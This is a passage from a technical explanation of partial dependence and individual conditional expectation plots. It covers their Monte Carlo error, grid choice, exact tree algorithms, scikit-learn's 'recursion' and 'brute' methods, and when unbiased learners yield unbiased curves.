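Reusing the same rows does not make every comparison more precise. Between $x_1 = -2$ and $x_1 = 2$, the estimated rise is $4(1 + \overline{x_2})$, which has variance $16/n$. Two separate samples would give $9/n$. An error in the slope moves the two ends of the line in opposite directions, so the errors add up in the difference. The reasons to reuse rows are the effect on the shape of the curve and what happens when the feature of interest does not interact with the others.

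### Centred curves and individual curves

Often an analyst cares only about how predictions change with the feature, and not about their level. A centred curve shows the change from a reference value $x^*$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S) - \widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x^*) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat f\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(x^*, x_C^{(i)}\big)\Big].$$

If the model is additive in the feature of interest, so that $\hat f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, the $h$ terms cancel within each row and the difference $\hat f(x_S, x_C) - \hat f(x^*, x_C)$ always equals $g(x_S) - g(x^*)$. A single row then gives the centred curve with no Monte Carlo error. The cancellation requires using the same rows at $x_S$ and $x^*$. If the differences vary between rows, the model contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of $x_S$ depends on $x_C$.

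Without its product term, the running function is additive. The centred curve is then exact, but with 500 rows the uncentred curve has a standard error of 0.032 because the average of $x_2^2/2$ varies from sample to sample. With the product term restored and the curve centred at zero, the variance of the estimate at $x_1$ is $x_1^2/n$. At $x_1 = 2$ with 500 rows, the standard error is 0.089, only slightly below the uncentred curve's 0.095, because nearly all the error at that point comes from the interaction.

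Heiß and colleagues saw the same contrast in a simulation that used the true function instead of a fitted model, with 50 sample sizes from ten to a million. The error of the centred curve fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for a feature with an interaction and was negligible at every sample size for a feature without one. The contrast was less clear with their fitted models, which they attribute to boosted trees learning interactions absent from the true function. The variance formula contains only $\hat f$, so a spurious interaction adds as much Monte Carlo error as a real one.

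#### Looking at the rows one by one

The individual curves show these interactions. Each curve is the model's prediction for one data row as the feature of interest changes, and each row of the table above is one such curve. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting all of them behind the partial dependence curve, and called these individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. The plot requires no extra predictions, since step 4 already produces every point on it.

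If the individual curves are parallel, the model is additive in that feature. In the running example, the four lines have slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3, and this spread makes the average slope uncertain.

In a more extreme example from Goldstein and colleagues, the mean outcome is $0.2X_1 - 5X_2$ when $X_3$ is negative and $0.2X_1 + 5X_2$ otherwise, and the two cases are equally likely. The partial dependence curve of their boosted model for $X_2$ is nearly flat, while half of the individual curves have slopes near $-5$ and half near $+5$. The average is also sensitive to which rows are sampled. If 55 rows in a sample of 100 have $X_3 \ge 0$, averaging the true function gives a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.

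When individual curves start at very different heights, it can be hard to see that they spread apart. Goldstein and colleagues therefore centre each curve at a reference value of the feature, and recommend using the smallest or largest observed value. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the centred curves for the age of the housing differ by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggests a reason, since predicted prices tend to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in the others.

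*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) centres at the mean of the feature instead. The choice of reference affects how much error the plot shows. In the running example the variance of the centred curve is $(x_1 - x^*)^2/n$, so with 500 rows the standard error at $x_1 = 2$ is 0.089 if the reference is 0 and 0.18 if it is $-2$. A reference at one end makes the plot easy to read, but the error is then largest at the other end.

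Palar and co-authors also turn the individual curves into a measure of importance. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve over the values of the feature, which is zero for a flat curve. They take the standard deviation of each individual curve and average the results. For the product $X_1X_2$ alone, the usual measure gives $X_1$ an importance of 0 and theirs gives about 0.8.

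A flexible learner rarely produces exactly parallel curves, even from additive data. To test whether non-parallel curves reflect a real interaction, Goldstein and colleagues fit an additive model and use it to create 19 artificial data sets that have no interaction with the feature. They retrain the original learner on each and hide the real plot among the 19 new ones. If a viewer can pick out the real plot, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. The evidence of an interaction was strong for the treatment variable in a clinical trial of depression and much weaker for acidity in a wine data set.

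### Choosing the grid

The grid determines the values at which the curve is computed and how much the reader has to rely on the straight lines drawn between them. It doesn't affect the height of the uncentred curve at any of those values. The usual options are equally spaced values and quantiles, which split the cases into groups of equal size.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends using quantiles or randomly chosen observed values as grid points. Equal spacing puts many points in the empty range between outliers and the rest of the data. Of 11 equally spaced points from $-3$ to 3 on the standard normal $X_1$, four lie beyond $\pm 2$, where fewer than 5% of cases are.

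The choice of grid matters more for a one-number summary of the curve. The true curve in the running example has slope 1, so its standard deviation over the population is 1. Over 100 equally spaced points from $-3$ to 3 it is 1.75, because rare values count as much as common ones. Centring the curve by subtracting its mean over the grid has the same weakness.

If we compute the curve only at quantiles, several points coincide when many cases share a value, such as zero rainfall, and a long tail may get only one or two points. A sensible compromise is to keep the quantiles, add any values that matter for the question, and mark along the axis where the cases are.

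The most common default is a grid of 100 equally spaced points between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the feature. According to its documentation, the *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses this grid. If the feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, the grid has one point per distinct value. In the running example the percentiles are about $\pm 1.64$, so a default plot would stop short of $x_1 = 2$. Since version 1.7, users can supply any list of values instead.

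Even a fine grid can miss a narrow change in the curve. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the example of television viewing that jumps between 11:30 and 13:00, which a grid of 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses. For decision trees, a finite set of points gives the exact curve. Each split compares a feature with a threshold, so the prediction can change only where the feature crosses one. The curve is flat between neighbouring thresholds, so one point in each interval is enough. In a fraud detection model, 66 such points reproduced the curve for transaction amount exactly, while 100 equally spaced points still misplaced its jumps.

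#### Categories and pairs of features

A categorical feature needs no grid. The analyst sets the feature to one category in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each category. In the bicycle example this gives four numbers, one per season, and the model predicts fewer rentals in winter. A bar chart suits these results better than a line plot, since the categories usually have no order. Many models store a category as several columns of zeros and ones, and changing only one of these could make a day both summer and winter. Changing the original column before converting it to zeros and ones avoids this.

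For two features of interest, the grid contains every pair of values and the result is a surface. The surface can reveal an interaction that the separate curves average away. The interaction at a pair of values $(x_j, x_k)$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_j, x_k) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_k) + \mathbb{E}[\hat f(X)],$$

which is zero everywhere if the model is additive in the two features. In the running example there are no other features to average over, so the surface is $f$ itself. The two curves are $x_1 + \tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12x_2^2$, and the mean prediction is 1.4, so the interaction comes to $x_1x_2 + 0.9$. The shape is right, but the level is off by 0.9, as it was for the linear regression. A reader should look at how this quantity varies and not at its level.

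### The cost, and how many rows to use

Computing one curve takes one prediction for each pair of grid value and row. With 100 grid values and 10,000 rows, that is a million predictions. A surface on a 100 by 100 grid takes 100 million with the same 10,000 rows. Halving the Monte Carlo error takes four times as many rows. In the running example, reducing the standard error at $x_1 = 2$ to 0.01 would take 45,000 rows.

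When the number of predictions is fixed, it is often better to use more rows and fewer grid points. With 10,000 predictions, using 100 grid values and 100 rows gives a standard error of 0.21 at $x_1 = 2$, while using 20 grid values and 500 rows gives 0.095. If the curve is smooth, the coarser grid loses little detail.

The smallest safe subsample depends on the model. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark data sets. They used partial dependence functions to measure the importance of the leading main effects and interactions, both with all the rows and with subsamples. The two measurements differed by more than 30% in 18 data sets when the subsample had 50 rows, and in 9 when it had 100.

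One suggestion is to compare the estimate from, say, 100 rows with the estimate from 200. This is easy and will catch a sample that is far too small, but one close match is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the 200 rows include the 100, the gap between the two estimates at $x_1 = 2$ has a standard deviation of 0.15 in the running example. The error of the 200-row estimate has the same standard deviation but is uncorrelated with the gap, so the gap can be small by chance even when the error is large. The standard error computed from the spread of the predictions is a better guide and requires no further predictions.

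### Exact and faster methods for trees

For decision trees, an analyst can get exactly the same average with far less work. A tree sorts each case into one of its leaves and predicts the value stored there. Write $c_j$ for the value in leaf $j$. A case reaches the leaf if its feature of interest lies within certain limits $A_{j,S}$ and its other features lie within limits $A_{j,C}$. Substituting this into the Monte Carlo average gives

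$$\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_{\hat f}(x_S) = \sum_j c_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[x_S \in A_{j,S}\big] \cdot \frac{\#\{i : x_C^{(i)} \in A_{j,C}\}}{n}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the share of rows whose complementary features satisfy the leaf's conditions. It doesn't depend on $x_S$, so the program can count the rows once and reuse the shares at every grid value. The program then averages the trees' curves for a forest or adds them up for a boosted model.

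FastPD, introduced by Liu and colleagues, works in two stages. It first passes the rows down each tree and records which rows would reach each leaf if the splits on a given set of features were ignored. Then, for each grid value, it looks up the shares of rows recorded at the leaves. Computation grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid values, whereas in the ordinary method it grows with their product. The number of records multiplies with each new feature on the path to a leaf, so memory limits the method to fairly shallow trees.

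Woodelf++, from Wettenstein and colleagues, adapts an earlier algorithm for Shapley values. It handles each path through the tree separately, treating each split on the path as a yes-or-no condition met either by the grid value or by the data row's own value. It also combines the grids for all the features into one small table, whose kth row holds the kth grid value of every feature, so that one run produces all the curves.

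Its developers compared running times on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a boosted model of 100 trees. Each time is for computing the curves for all the features, and the scikit-learn times are for its ordinary method.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | Woodelf++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 grid values per feature | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 100 grid values per feature | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
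| Every threshold in the model | 59.3 minutes | 98 seconds | 11.8 seconds |
| All pairs of features, 5 values each | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

The tree methods take almost the same time for 5 grid values as for 100, because they spend nearly all of it processing the rows. They are fast enough that there is little reason to subsample for a tree model. Other models still need the ordinary average. An analyst could train trees to imitate such a model and apply FastPD to those trees, but Liu and co-authors point out that this adds another layer of approximation.

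### scikit-learn's "recursion" and "brute" methods

In scikit-learn, "brute" is the six-step calculation, and "recursion" is a shortcut for trees that comes from Friedman's original article. The scikit-learn user guide, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, describes how recursion works. As the program moves down the tree, it follows the branch that fits the grid value at each split on the feature of interest. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training cases that took it. The result is the weighted average of the values in the leaves it reaches.

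Weighting each branch by the share of training cases that took it is a problem because that share is calculated only from the cases that reached the split, and earlier splits may already have selected those cases by the feature of interest.

Suppose a tree in the running example first asks whether $X_1$ is above 0 and then, on both sides, whether $X_2$ is above 0. With plenty of training data, its four leaves hold the mean outcome in each quadrant:

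| | $X_2 \le 0$ | $X_2 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \le 0$ | 0.75 | $-0.28$ |
| $X_1 > 0$ | 0.28 | 2.52 |

Half of all cases have $X_2 > 0$, so this tree's partial dependence for $x_1 > 0$ is $(0.28 + 2.52)/2 = 1.40$, and "brute" gives this value. The "recursion" method follows the right branch at the split on $X_1$, then weights the branches below it by their shares of the training cases there. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated, about 86% of those cases have $X_2 > 0$, so "recursion" gives 2.20. For $x_1 \le 0$, "brute" gives 0.24 and "recursion" gives 0.60. The step at zero is therefore 1.16 with "brute" and 1.60 with "recursion".

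Now suppose the tree splits on $X_2$ first and $X_1$ second. The four leaves, and therefore all the predictions, stay the same. But the program now reaches the $X_2$ split with all the training cases, weights each side by one half, and gets 1.40. Two trees that make identical predictions thus have different "recursion" curves because their splits are in a different order. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a popular method of computing Shapley values that uses the same shortcut, and show that the method's error does not necessarily approach zero as the amount of data grows.

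In the first tree, "recursion" gave the conditional average of the model's predictions, and in the second tree the marginal one. In a large ensemble it gives a mixture of the two that depends on how the trees grew, so the result is neither of the curves an analyst might have chosen. According to the user guide, the methods should generally agree closely, and disagreements come from unlikely combinations of correlated features. In the benchmark with 96 data sets, however, importances from the shortcut, which uses the whole training set but with the wrong weights, differed from the exact ones by more than 30% on 33 of them, compared with 9 for exact averaging over only 100 rows.

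scikit-learn uses "recursion" by default for the models that support it, which are regression trees, random forest regressors and the library's gradient boosting models. This has several other consequences:

- **Scale.** For a classifier, "recursion" always reports the decision function, which for a boosted model with two classes is the log odds, while "brute" reports probabilities by default if the model provides them. Converting afterwards doesn't help, because the average comes first. If half the cases have log odds of $-4$ and half have 2, the mean of $-1$ converts to a probability of 0.27, but the mean probability is 0.45.
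- **Starting value.** For the two older gradient boosting classes, but not the newer histogram-based ones, "recursion" leaves out the prediction from which boosting starts. Normally this shifts the whole curve by a constant. If the user has supplied a starting model whose predictions vary, the curve is wrong.
- **Data.** With "recursion", the rows that the user passes in determine only the grid. The average always refers to the training data, even if the user supplied held-out rows.
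- **Individual curves and weights.** Both require "brute", so adding individual curves to a plot can move the average curve as well.

Setting the method to "brute" avoids all four problems. If that takes too long, a random subsample of rows is usually the safer economy.

### Other software

Outside scikit-learn, *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists the packages iml, pdp and DALEX for R, and PDPBox, effector and PiML for Python. Goldstein and colleagues provide individual and centred curves in the R package ICEbox. FastPD is part of the R package glex. Wettenstein and colleagues report that glex can evaluate the curves only at the rows it averages over, so they had to extend it for their comparison. Their own Python package, Woodelf++, also runs on graphics processors, and its exact results matched scikit-learn's. It can also compute the approximate curve, and does so when the user gives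 it no rows to average over.

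## When an unbiased model gives an unbiased curve

For a fixed model and independent rows, the Monte Carlo average is an unbiased estimate of that model's own curve. An analyst who wants to learn about the world needs more than this, because the model's curve may itself be wrong. Molnar and colleagues proved a condition under which the errors average out. If a learner's predictions, averaged over training sets, equal the true regression function at every point, then its partial dependence curves, averaged over training sets, equal the true partial dependence curve:

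$$\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)] = f(x)\ \text{for every } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big] = \mathrm{PD}_f(x_S).$$

People often speak of an "unbiased model" here, but bias is a property of the learner. A single fitted model just has errors.

### The proof and its conditions

The proof swaps the order of two averages. Let the averaging sample be $n$ rows that had no influence on training, and write $\mathbb{E}_D$ for the average over possible samples of this kind. Then

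$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_F\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{i}\hat f\big(x_S, X_C^{(i)}\big)\Big]
&= \mathbb{E}_F\,\mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big] && \text{(rows independent of the model)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big] && \text{(Fubini's theorem)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\big[f(x_S, X_C)\big] && \text{(unbiased learner)}\\
&= \mathrm{PD}_f(x_S) && \text{(definition)}
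\end{aligned}
$$

When the model is independent of the rows we average over, we can treat it as fixed while the rows vary. Averaging over the training rows breaks this independence and can bias the curve even if the model is unbiased. In the running example, suppose a learner predicts $f(x_1,x_2) + \bar x_2\,x_2$, where $\bar x_2$ is the mean of $X_2$ in the training set. Its predictions are unbiased at every point because $\bar x_2$ is zero on average. The extra term also has mean zero when averaged over fresh rows, but over the training rows its average is $\bar x_2^2$, which has mean $1/n$. With 100 training rows, the curve for $X_1$ is therefore 0.01 too high on average.

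Fubini's theorem allows the swap if the predictions are integrable, meaning that their absolute value has a finite mean over both training sets and rows. The proof in Molnar and colleagues' preprint makes the stricter assumption that predictions are bounded, while Heiß and colleagues assume only integrability. Few practical learners violate integrability. For an example of one that does, suppose a learner draws a straight line through two training cases with one normal feature and normal noise. The error in its slope is a ratio of two normal variables with mean zero. This ratio has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist, so there is no expected curve to compare with the true one. With three training cases, the mean exists.

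The most demanding condition is that the learner must be unbiased at every point included in the average, however rare that point is in the data. Among cases with $x_1 = 2$, about 99.7% have an $X_2$ between 0.49 and 3.11, but the partial dependence calculation puts 69% of its weight outside that range. A learner could be unbiased inside the corresponding range for every $x_1$ and, outside that range, repeat its prediction at the nearest edge, much as a decision tree does. It would be biased for only 0.3% of cases, but its expected curve at $x_1 = 2$ would be 3.7 instead of 2.5.

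*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) addresses the same difficulty more generally. Smoothing a learner's predictions to do well in one population may remove details that matter when an analyst averages the predictions over another population, as in partial dependence.

### The curve's bias is the learner's average bias

The same swap of averages works when the learner is biased. Heiß and colleagues use it to derive an identity that contains the theorem as a special case:

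$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[\mathrm{PD}_{\hat f}(x_S)\big] - \mathrm{PD}_f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\Big[\mathbb{E}_F\big[\hat f(x_S, X_C)\big] - f(x_S, X_C)\Big].$$

The curve's bias at $x_S$ equals the learner's bias averaged over the complementary features, so if the learner is unbiased everywhere, the curve is too.

With plenty of data, the linear regression from the running example predicts $1.4 + x_1$, so its bias at $(x_1, x_2)$ is $1.4 - x_2^2/2 - x_1x_2$. That is $+2.9$ at $(2, -1)$ and $-3.8$ at $(2, 1.8)$. Averaged over $X_2$, the squared term becomes $-0.5$ and the product term becomes zero, so the average bias is 0.9, which matches the constant we found before.

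Suppose a learner shrinks every prediction by 20%, so that its average prediction is $0.8f$. Its expected curve for $X_1$ is $0.8x_1 + 0.4$. The slope is 0.8 instead of 1, and at $x_1 = 2$ the curve is 0.5 too low. Averaging over 45,000 rows instead of 500 reduces the Monte Carlo standard error there from 0.076 to 0.008 but doesn't change the bias. Real learners more often shrink towards the mean outcome, 1.4, than towards zero. The expected curve is then $0.8x_1 + 0.68$, which is closer to the truth in level but still has a slope of 0.8.

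Other biases disappear from one curve but remain in another. Suppose the learner's average prediction is $f(x_1, x_2) + d\,x_2$, where $d$ is a nonzero constant. In the curve for $X_1$, the extra term averages to $d\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$, so the curve is unbiased although the learner is biased almost everywhere. Pointwise unbiasedness is thus sufficient for an unbiased curve but not necessary. In the curve for $X_2$, the extra term remains, and the expected curve is $x_2^2/2 + d\,x_2$. With $d = 0.5$, its value at $x_2 = 2$ is 3, while the true value is 2.

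| Learner's bias at $(x_1, x_2)$ | Bias of the curve for $X_1$ | Bias of the curve for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d\,x_2$ | 0 | $d\,x_2$ |
| $d\,x_1$ | $d\,x_1$ | 0 |
| $d\,x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $-0.2f$ (shrinkage by 20%) | $-0.2x_1 - 0.1$ | $-0.1x_2^2$ |
| $1.4 - x_2^2/2 - x_1x_2$ (linear regression) | 0.9 | $1.4 - x_2^2/2$ |

Whether bias cancels depends on the population over which the analyst averages. Among cases with $X_2 > 0$, where $X_2$ has a mean of 0.8, the bias $d\,x_2$ no longer cancels and raises the curve for $X_1$ by $0.8d$. Bias does not cancel in individual curves. For example, a bias of $d\,x_1x_2$ leaves both partial dependence curves correct but gives nearly every individual curve the wrong slope.

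If only the shape of the curve matters, the model's bias just has to average to the same number at every $x_S$, because centring the curve then removes it. This is why the linear regression gets the effect of $X_1$ exactly right.

### What the theorem does not promise

#### An accurate curve from one training set

The theorem concerns the average curve over many training sets, but an analyst normally has only one. Curves from different training sets can scatter widely around the true curve and still average to it.

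Heiß and colleagues' simulations include the running function, with two irrelevant features added. One learner was a generalised additive model, which sums smooth functions of single features and of pairs of features. When they deliberately overfitted it to 10,000 cases, its centred curve for $X_1$ had a bias of only 0.06 but a variance of 0.23. A typical curve was therefore off by almost half a unit, compared with a standard deviation of about 1 for the true curve over the same grid.

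Well-tuned boosted trees had the opposite problem. Their variance was 0.004, but their bias was 0.42, down from 0.54 with 1,250 cases. Refitting them many times would give almost the same wrong curve each time. The smooth model had a much lower bias of 0.02 after tuning, probably because the running function is smooth and trees predict constants outside the range of their data.

#### An unbiased curve on another scale

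Adding quantities or multiplying them by a constant gives the same result whether it is done before or after averaging, but applying a curved function generally doesn't. By Jensen's inequality, if a function bends upwards, its average value is at least as large as its value at the average input.

Suppose the true probability of an outcome at some point is 0.7, and a classifier predicts 0.5 after half of all training sets and 0.9 after the other half. Its average prediction is 0.7, so it is unbiased on the probability scale. The log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the two predictions are 0 and 2.20. Their mean is 1.10, which converts back to a probability of 0.75, but the true log odds are 0.85, so the classifier is biased on the log-odds scale. A learner with any appreciable variance will generally be biased on at least one of the two scales, and the theorem holds only on the scale where the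 learner is unbiased. Users can easily switch scales in software without noticing. For example, the changelog of the R package pdp on CRAN lists an option to return probabilities instead of a centred logit, which is a variant of the log odds.

The same thing happens when analysts model the logarithm of an outcome. If log prices at each point are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, converting a perfect model's predictions back to money gives the median price, which is 12% below the mean. The partial dependence curve is therefore also 12% too low.

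Summaries of a curve are often non-linear too. The highest point of an unbiased estimate is on average at least as high as the true peak, because the maximum tends to fall at grid values where the error is positive. If the true curve is flat, a noisy unbiased estimate still varies across the grid, so its standard deviation is positive and a feature with no effect gets some importance.

#### Unbiased permutation importance

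Permutation feature importance is a measure that analysts often report next to partial dependence. It shuffles one feature's values among the rows and records how much the model's loss goes up. The true importance is the same quantity for $f$. With squared loss, the expected loss again splits into noise, squared bias and variance, and the noise cancels when we subtract the original loss from the shuffled loss. If the learner is unbiased, Molnar and colleagues show that the importance is still off by

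$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_F\,\hat f(\tilde X_S, X_C)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_F\,\hat f(X_S, X_C)\big],$$

where $\tilde X_S$ is the shuffled feature. This is the learner's variance at shuffled points minus its variance at real ones. It is zero if the feature is independent of the others, since shuffling then produces the same kind of rows as before. It is also zero if the analyst draws new values of the feature from its distribution given the others. Otherwise shuffling moves rows to places with little training data, where the variance is usually higher, and the importance comes out too large.

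Suppose the two features still have a correlation of 0.9, but the outcome is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_2$ has no effect. A linear regression on both features is then unbiased everywhere, and its expected partial dependence curve for $X_2$ is correctly flat. But the expected permutation importance of $X_2$ is about 0.09 with 100 training cases and 0.53 with 20, when it should be zero. For comparison, the true importance of $X_1$ is 2. The curve is linear in the predictions, so its expected value doesn't depend on their variance, whereas permutation importance uses squared loss, so its expected value does.

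### Why most learners are biased

Molnar and colleagues call unbiasedness a critical assumption for learning about the world from these curves. They say that the choice of model class, regularisation, feature selection and too little training data can each violate it, and that the effect of particular biases on the curves still needs study.

There is reason to doubt that any flexible learner satisfies this condition exactly. *Nonexistence of Informative Unbiased Estimators in Singular Problems* (Liu and Brown, 1993) proves that no informative unbiased estimator exists for a class of problems that includes most problems where the best achievable error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Estimating a regression function without assuming its form is a standard example. The intuition is that the training data contain no case at exactly $x$, so the learner has to use nearby cases, whose mean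 outcomes are slightly different.

Minimising prediction error also pushes learners towards bias. Take an unbiased prediction with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and multiply it by a constant $c$. The expected squared error is $(1-c)^2m^2 + c^2v$, which is smallest at $c = m^2/(m^2+v)$. If the standard deviation is half of $m$, the best $c$ is 0.8, which is the 20% shrinkage from before. So tuning a model on held-out error does not remove bias, and can add it. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) found that models corrected for bias generally had a higher mean squared error than the originals.

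#### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation is any penalty or restriction that keeps a model simple. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) explains how the resulting bias affects the plug-in estimate of a treatment effect, which is the average difference between a model's predictions with and without the treatment. This estimate is the change in the partial dependence curve when the treatment goes from 0 to 1. The bias enters it linearly, so the estimate approaches the truth at the same slow rate as the model.

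Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients. With a single standardised feature, many cases and a penalty equal to a quarter of the number of cases, it multiplies the coefficient by 0.8. Ridge distorts the curve more when features are correlated. Let the outcome again be $X_1$ plus noise, with $X_2$ irrelevant and a correlation of 0.9 between the features. Under the same penalty, the coefficients are 0.58 on $X_1$ and 0.30 on $X_2$. For a case with both features equal to 2, the prediction is 1.77 instead of 2, an error of 12%. But the partial dependence curve for $X_1$ has a slope of 0.58 instead of 1, and the curve for $X_2$ rises when it should be flat. The penalty shifts weight between the features because the data contain few cases in which they differ much, and partial dependence averages over such cases.

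Early stopping has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Many learners start from a flat prediction and improve it in small steps. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, 15 steps leave $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of the original gap. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) explains theoretically why stopping gradient descent early gives prediction errors so similar to those of a ridge penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that the two can substitute for each other. In its simulations, early stopping helped only when the ridge penalty was below its optimal value.

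#### Averaging within leaves

A tree predicts the average outcome in each leaf, so within a leaf it is flat while the truth may slope. *Analysis of purely random forests bias* (2014) works this out for a simplified forest with one uniformly distributed feature between 0 and 1. For a tree with $k$ leaves, the squared bias averaged over the feature is approximately

$$\frac{1}{12k^2}\int_0^1 f'(x)^2\,dx .$$

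For a slope of 1 and ten leaves, this gives a typical error of 0.03. Averaging many trees whose leaves start at random places removes most of this error, because a point near the right edge of a leaf in one tree is near the left edge of a leaf in another. If the second derivative of $f$ is at most 1 in size, the forest's bias is at most 0.0017 away from the ends of the feature's range.

At each edge, the errors all have the same sign. For a function with slope 1, the forest is about 0.025 too low at the upper end. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) explains that leaves cannot be centred on a point near the boundary, so if the function is rising, most of a point's neighbours at the upper end have lower means. Flattening at the ends of a forest's curve may therefore be an artefact. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) reduces the problem by fitting a local regression to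 the neighbouring cases instead of averaging them.

#### Omitted features

A model without $X_2$ can at best learn the conditional mean curve. Its average bias at $x_1 = 2$ is 4.8 relative to the true partial dependence curve with both features in $f$. Feature selection can change the target in this way without the analyst noticing. For example, if a Lasso drops one of two correlated features, the resulting curve is for a smaller set of features than the analyst started with.

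### Why the bias is hard to measure

Measuring a learner's bias is routine in simulations, where the true mean is known. *A Unified Framework for Random Forest Prediction Error Estimation* (2019) fixed 2,000 test points, refitted its forests many times, and compared the average prediction at each point with the true mean. With real data, refitting on resampled data gives a rough estimate of the average prediction, but it can only be compared with noisy outcomes because the true mean is unknown.

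A common substitute is to plot predictions against observed outcomes and look for shrinkage. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions* (2020) fitted random forests to seven public data sets and found that, in all seven, predictions were too conservative for outcomes far from the mean. Some of this is probably real bias. But a perfect model would show the same pattern, as *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) points out, because the highest outcomes are high partly because of noise, which no model can predict. In the running example, $f$ has a variance of 5.11. If the noise has a variance of 1.28, regressing the perfect predictions $f(x)$ on the observed outcomes gives a slope of 0.8, so the perfect model appears to shrink by 20%.

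Grouping cases by their prediction instead of their outcome avoids this problem, since the mean outcome in each group should match the prediction. But passing this check proves little about the curve. A model that predicts 1.4 for everyone passes perfectly and has a flat curve. The ideal model that uses only $X_1$ also passes perfectly, but its curve is 4.8 too high at $x_1 = 2$.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that if the features are continuous, no confidence interval for $f(x)$ can be valid for every possible distribution and also shrink to zero width as data accumulate. For features with a limited number of possible values, Lee and Barber (2021) found in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that shrinking intervals are possible only if the effective number of values is smaller than the square of the sample size. With 1,000 cases, that limit is about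 a million, and 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, already exceed it. Analysts can still get shrinking intervals by assuming that $f$ is smooth, but then the bound on the bias depends on that assumption being correct.

We can still detect large biases where there are data. The mean of outcome minus prediction over held-out cases in a region estimates the model's average error there. For the linear regression, this mean is about 3.9 among cases with $X_1$ near 2, which is easy to notice. The check works much less well at the points that matter most to the curve, such as $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = -1$. Practically no held-out case has these values, and if such cases were impossible, $f$ would not be defined there.

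## Choosing the data to average over

Most analysts have one data set, and they need it both to fit the model and to supply the averaging sample. They can use it in three ways:

- Fit the model to all the rows and average over those same rows.
- Fit the model to most of the rows, often 80%, and average over the held-out rest.
- Cross-validate. Split the rows into, say, five folds, fit a model to four of them and average over the fifth. Do this for each fold in turn, and take the mean of the five curves.

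Goldstein and colleagues define the estimate as an average over the other features' values in the training data, while Molnar and colleagues use held-out rows. Training rows give a larger sample, but the average has been proved unbiased for the model's partial dependence curve only when it uses held-out rows.

### How training rows can bias the curve

That proof requires rows that had no influence on the model. The example in the previous section, where a learner used the training mean of $X_2$, broke this condition. Its bias was only $1/n$, but the bias can be much larger in other cases.

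Suppose a learner memorises its training cases. When a row's $X_2$ value matches a training case, the model returns that case's recorded outcome, whatever $X_1$ is. For any other row it returns the true $f(x_1, x_2)$. Because $X_2$ is continuous, a new case practically never matches, so the model's partial dependence curve is exactly $x_1 + \tfrac12$. But the Monte Carlo calculation overwrites only $X_1$, so every training row still matches itself at every grid value. The average over training rows is therefore a flat line at the mean outcome, about 1.4. At $x_1 = 2$ it is 1.1 too low, and more data does not reduce the error. A deep decision tree can behave much like this if its features include a customer number.

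Ordinary overfitting does less harm. A flexible model that has learned the noise in one case's outcome repeats it mainly near that case's features. The noise has mean zero, so it makes the curve vary more between training sets but mostly averages out over them. Partial dependence also doesn't compare predictions with recorded outcomes. Permutation importance does, so memorising inflates it on training data, which is why Molnar and colleagues insist on unseen data for it.

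*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) takes the same precaution with Shapley values. It computes them on rows not used for training, validation or testing, on the grounds that training rows would inflate the credit given to features the model has memorised. This is consistent with a more relaxed view of partial dependence, because analysts usually rank features by the mean absolute Shapley value, and absolute values cannot cancel as signed errors do in a partial dependence curve.

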